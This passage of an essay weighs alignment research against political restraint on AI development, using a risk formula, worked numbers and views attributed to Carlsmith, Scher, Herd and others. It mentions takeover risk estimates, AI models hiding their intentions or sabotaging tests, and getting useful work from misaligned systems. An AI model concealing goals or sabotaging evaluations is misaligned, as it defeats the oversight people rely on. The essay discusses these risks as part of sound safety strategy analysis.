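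Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 10 percent, *a* is 70 percent and *b* is 5 percent. The total risk is then 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 63.5 percent. The table shows how much each kind of work would have to achieve to match the other.

| Change from the starting point | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Alignment work lowers *a* from 70% to 35% | 32% |
| Restraint work raises *s* from 10% to 58% | 32% |
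| Alignment work lowers *a* from 70% to 65% | 59% |
| Restraint work raises *s* from 10% to 17% | 59% |

If alignment researchers could halve the risk on the current path, campaigners would have to raise their chance of success from low to above 50 percent to do as much good. If the researchers could only lower the risk to 65 percent, campaigners would have to raise their chance by about seven percentage points.

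At the starting point, lowering *a* by one percentage point reduces the total risk by 0.9 points, because restraint has a 90 percent chance of failing. Raising *s* by one point reduces it by 0.65 points, because *a* is 65 points higher than *b*. A point of progress on alignment is therefore worth about 1.4 times as much as a point on restraint, a small advantage given how likely restraint is to fail. A group that could raise *s* by three points with the same effort as lowering *a* by two would reduce the total risk more by working on restraint.

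Premise 4 therefore depends mostly on how much a given amount of effort would change each number. Carlsmith thinks people often overlook this and reject restraint because "that will never work", when they should compare the expected value of a little more effort on each side. Even if restraint will probably fail, more effort on it could still help more than the same effort spent elsewhere.

The commenter in the 2025 thread said that alignment on the default path looked like "our biggest potential out by an order of magnitude". If this also held for extra effort, then in the example, the effort needed to raise *s* by one point would have to lower *a* by about seven points if spent on alignment instead. That could be right, but the commenter didn't estimate how far campaigning might raise *s*, so the thread gives little reason to believe it.

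### What the formula leaves out

A whole field might halve the risk over several years, but the next person to join would contribute only a small part of that. If earlier researchers have already taken the easiest problems, that person would contribute less than the average. The commenter thought this had not happened yet on the hardest parts of alignment, where so few people were working that a few more might help noticeably.

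Work on restraint, by contrast, may achieve nothing visible for years and then quickly become useful. A treaty drafted when no government wants one could become very valuable in the month after a frightening accident, which is one reason Scher and colleagues published their draft. Carlsmith also warns against judging the prospects for restraint by the present political climate, because AI will affect more people's lives and evidence of danger may accumulate. Someone who waits for that evidence before learning about verification may be too late to help.

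People also differ in what they are good at. Suppose that over a career a machine-learning researcher could lower *a* by 0.02 percentage points or raise *s* by 0.01. She would reduce the total risk by 0.018 points through alignment work and by 0.0065 through restraint. A former arms control negotiator with the opposite abilities would reduce it by 0.009 points through alignment work and by 0.013 through restraint. Each would do more good in their own field, even though they agree about every number in the formula. The post similarly concedes that campaigning takes so much skill and reputation that most people may be unable to do it well.

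Money is a separate question from talent. The commenter had heard that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was holding back money because it saw too few good alignment projects. If so, an extra million dollars might achieve little in alignment and more in research on inspections. The commenter still wanted funders to pay for weaker alignment projects, reasoning that people would at least spend time thinking about the problem and that donors would give more once the world was frightened enough.

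Both sides of the exchange thought the scarcest resource was people who understand the problem. The commenter suggested paying people to study all of it, since a funder can judge whether somebody has mastered a curriculum more easily than whether their research is any good. The best teachers would have to take time away from their own research, but the students could go on to work on either alignment or restraint. A funder could therefore support them without first deciding whether premise 4 was true.

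AI systems might eventually do much of the alignment research. Carlsmith thinks they would be harder to use for restraint, which depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. If he is right, there is a case for putting more human effort into restraint now, because copies of a capable model could later do years of alignment research in a few months but could not make a president trust an inspector. This case is weaker if the first automated researchers need careful supervision by people who have spent years on alignment, as Carlsmith's own hopes for them suggest.

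The choice between alignment and restraint also depends on how much a person believes government involvement would help, not only on how likely they think doom is. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Herd wrote that if alignment is very hard, people must shut AI development down or will probably die, and that if it is less hard, they should mainly work on alignment. Someone replied that a person could expect doom and still think government involvement would make it more likely. Another person could think the danger is moderate and still want governments to end the race because that would reduce it further.

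### Whether the two kinds of work help each other

In the formula, the two kinds of work are partly substitutes. If alignment researchers lowered *a* to 35 percent, raising *s* by a point would reduce the total risk by only 0.3 points instead of 0.65, because a race would be less dangerous.

The formula treats *b*, the risk after a successful halt, as fixed, but *b* depends on how the time is used. If nobody worked on alignment or a substitute for it during the halt, *b* would be as high as *a* when development resumed, and the halt would only have postponed the danger. Restraint is therefore worth more when alignment researchers are ready to use the time, and some of their methods would be useful with or without a halt.

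The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues depends on alignment research, because the conditions that might justify lifting its restrictions include an alignment field with years of success at solving relevant problems and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Without alignment researchers, nobody could meet these conditions, and governments would have to keep the halt forever or end it without knowing whether that was safe.

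Scher and colleagues nonetheless call preventing superintelligence until people have dealt with the catastrophic risks "the only acceptable solution". They think a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since regulators in industries such as nuclear power require strict precautions against far smaller dangers. They also doubt that a short pause would be enough, even with automated research. Early AGI may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and a more capable system would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to believe that the early systems were aligned or that they could get useful work from misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues accept that relying on automated research might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble.

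In the example, neither kind of work could easily reduce the risk to 10 percent on its own. Campaigners would have to raise *s* to about 92 percent, or researchers lower *a* to about 11 percent. Together they could reach 10 percent with *s* at 50 percent and *a* at 15 percent, which is still extremely ambitious. The 10 percent standard gives governments a good reason to reject the current path, but it does little to help an individual decide how to spend the next year.

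Some advocates of restraint go further and want people to give up technical work on alignment. Carlsmith thinks this would make sense for someone highly confident that humanity survives only if it bans advanced AI for several decades. For such a person, *a* is close to 100 percent and no researcher can change it. Carlsmith does not think anyone should be that confident, and he sees many realistic situations, with and without restraint, in which alignment work would make a difference. The commenter replied similarly to the advice to aim for a pause if nothing else would be enough, saying that people could call for a slowdown and stress how hard alignment is while also working on it.

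Alignment research could also help to persuade governments. An official may dismiss an argument about hypothetical goals but take notice if a researcher can show a model hiding its intentions or sabotaging a test. Such evidence would be most useful to negotiators if scientists in Washington and Beijing could each reproduce it. A reliable test for concealed goals could also help, because governments could then agree in advance on what a company must prove before it trains its next model. They may find a pause easier to accept if there is a clear way to end it.

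But visible work on alignment can also make racing look acceptable. A company with a respected safety team can tell officials that it is handling the problem, and its engineers may feel they are doing the right thing. In the example, if researchers lowered *a* from 70 to 65 percent but their work reassured governments, *s* would have to fall from 10 to 2.5 percent to cancel the benefit. If *s* had started at 50 percent, a fall to 46 percent would be enough. False reassurance is therefore a greater danger when governments are seriously considering restraint.

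How people talk about their work may matter as much as what they work on. Herd noted that MIRI must tell the public that alignment will almost certainly fail if development continues, while people who hope to align AGI must say that they might succeed. He worried that the two messages would cancel each other out, and that outsiders would use the disagreement as an excuse to ignore both groups. He suggested a compromise of working hard on alignment while slowing AI progress as much as possible. He was not sure this was right, and he left out a complete shutdown because he saw "almost zero chance" that humanity would give up the prize of strong AGI.

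Scher and colleagues could not accept that last part, because they are asking for a shutdown, but they could accept much of the rest. Both camps can truthfully tell an official that nobody currently knows how to align superintelligence and that more time would help. They disagree about how much time would be enough, but an official who has not yet agreed to any delay can take a first step without settling that question.

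### What partial restraint is worth

The formula also treats restraint as either succeeding or failing. Carlsmith describes several forms of restraint between a global halt and an unrestricted race. A company can "burn a lead" by using its lead time for safety work without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race and put its resources into safety research that everyone can use. A national government can require all its AI companies to prove to an independent regulator that their next system is safe, much as it already does with aircraft.

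Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation than about international agreements, because the regulator does not need to build AI itself, and companies can keep competing and show their secrets to officials who do not work for a foreign rival. However, national regulation does not bind foreign rivals, who could soon catch up.

Carlsmith thinks a large international coalition could control chips well enough to be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years. He is much less sure about decades, because better algorithms would let a covert project manage with fewer chips. But he expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research anyway, since researchers would solve the easiest remaining problems first. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present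 race, although it might not be enough.

To include partial restraint in the example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a lasting halt, a 30 percent chance of a delay that reduces the risk to 50 percent, and a 60 percent chance of no restraint. The total risk is then 57.5 percent, six points lower than before. Moving one percentage point of probability from no restraint to a delay reduces the total risk by 0.2 points, compared with 0.65 points for moving it to a lasting halt. A campaigner should therefore aim for a delay if it is more than about three times as easy to achieve. That seems possible for a measure that only one legislature has to pass, but less obvious for a treaty, because China and the United States might need much the same inspectors for a three-year delay as for a 30-year one.

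The choice may be less stark in practice. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their halt in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between governments. Someone who wants a three-year delay could support the same first steps.

Delay also has downsides, which Carlsmith tries to estimate. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year, and an average person's risk of death at 0.75 percent a year. He calculates that, even if safe superintelligence would immediately end both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today. He thinks each year of delay could quite easily achieve that reduction for several years, but perhaps not for several decades.

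Carlsmith contrasts this with a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people now living. Bostrom concludes that they should generally want a delay of a few years at most, even if the risk starts at 99 percent, because the value of waiting depends on how much the risk falls each year. Carlsmith thinks leaving out future generations would be a serious moral error, and counting them makes a longer delay easier to justify. On either view, the value of waiting depends on how fast alignment research progresses, so alignment work affects how long a pause is worth having.

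Some forms of restraint could do harm. Carlsmith worries most that governments would give a few people dangerous control, either by merging AI development into one project or by letting one country enforce the rules through overwhelming military power. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states, and a badly designed law might cause a backlash without making anyone safer. These dangers support premise 4 better than the low odds of a treaty do, because a small chance of success can justify some effort, but not if failure would leave people worse off than if nobody had tried. The dangers are a weaker objection to simple measures such as protecting whistleblowers or preparing inspectors, which do not give anyone control of an AI system.

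### If a fast project is certain

Suppose premise 1 is certainly true, and at least one frontier project will keep advancing quickly whatever governments agree to. A complete halt is then impossible, so *s* is zero in the formula and the total risk is *a*. Alignment work matters in this case because somebody has to make that project's system safe.

But *a* also depends on the regime, so people who work on agreements can still reduce it. AI development continues under all five of Greenblatt's plans, yet his estimates of takeover risk range from 7 to 75 percent across them. Reducing the risk by even a small part of that difference would be worth a great deal of effort. The conclusion that people who understand the danger should concentrate on alignment therefore does not follow from premise 1 alone. It also depends on premise 4, even if a fast project is certain.

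A regime could change the number of projects. If each had an independent 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 56 percent with five projects, 28 percent with two and 15 percent with one. Real projects are not independent, since they use similar methods and could all share the same flaw. If they would all succeed or all fail at alignment, closing four of the five would not affect the risk of misalignment. It could still reduce the danger Herd described in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, where many groups control obedient AI and any of them could order an attack. Alignment researchers would also have fewer companies to persuade, but power would be concentrated in the ones that remained.

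The project's speed would matter too. Scher thinks that having American companies race ahead of China would gain only a couple of months for safety. If an agreement extended this to two years, premise 1 would still be true, because the project would still be advancing quickly by most standards, but its staff would have time for work that can't be done in a couple of months.

Which project was in front would also matter. A cautious company with a six-month lead could use the time for safety work, while a careless one might work on new products. An open project could also hire alignment researchers or ask outsiders to check its work. Making a careful, open project more likely to lead therefore makes alignment research more valuable, because the leading project would be more likely to use the results.

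If governments take some control of AGI projects, as *Seth Herd's Shortform* predicts, they will have a say in what the AI is for and which alignment methods the projects use. Researchers might then have to convince officials as well as engineers that a method is worth a delay.

The character of the people in charge could affect how much restraint is wise. Herd asked what kind of person Xi Jinping is, and found that analysts had called him "rational, ruthless, and resilient" without directly addressing his morals. Herd thought that if people knew Xi was not a sociopath, a sadist or a reckless ideologue, they could push for slower AGI development in the West much more safely and effectively. It would then be less disastrous for an American project to lose its lead to China, so its leaders could spend longer on alignment.
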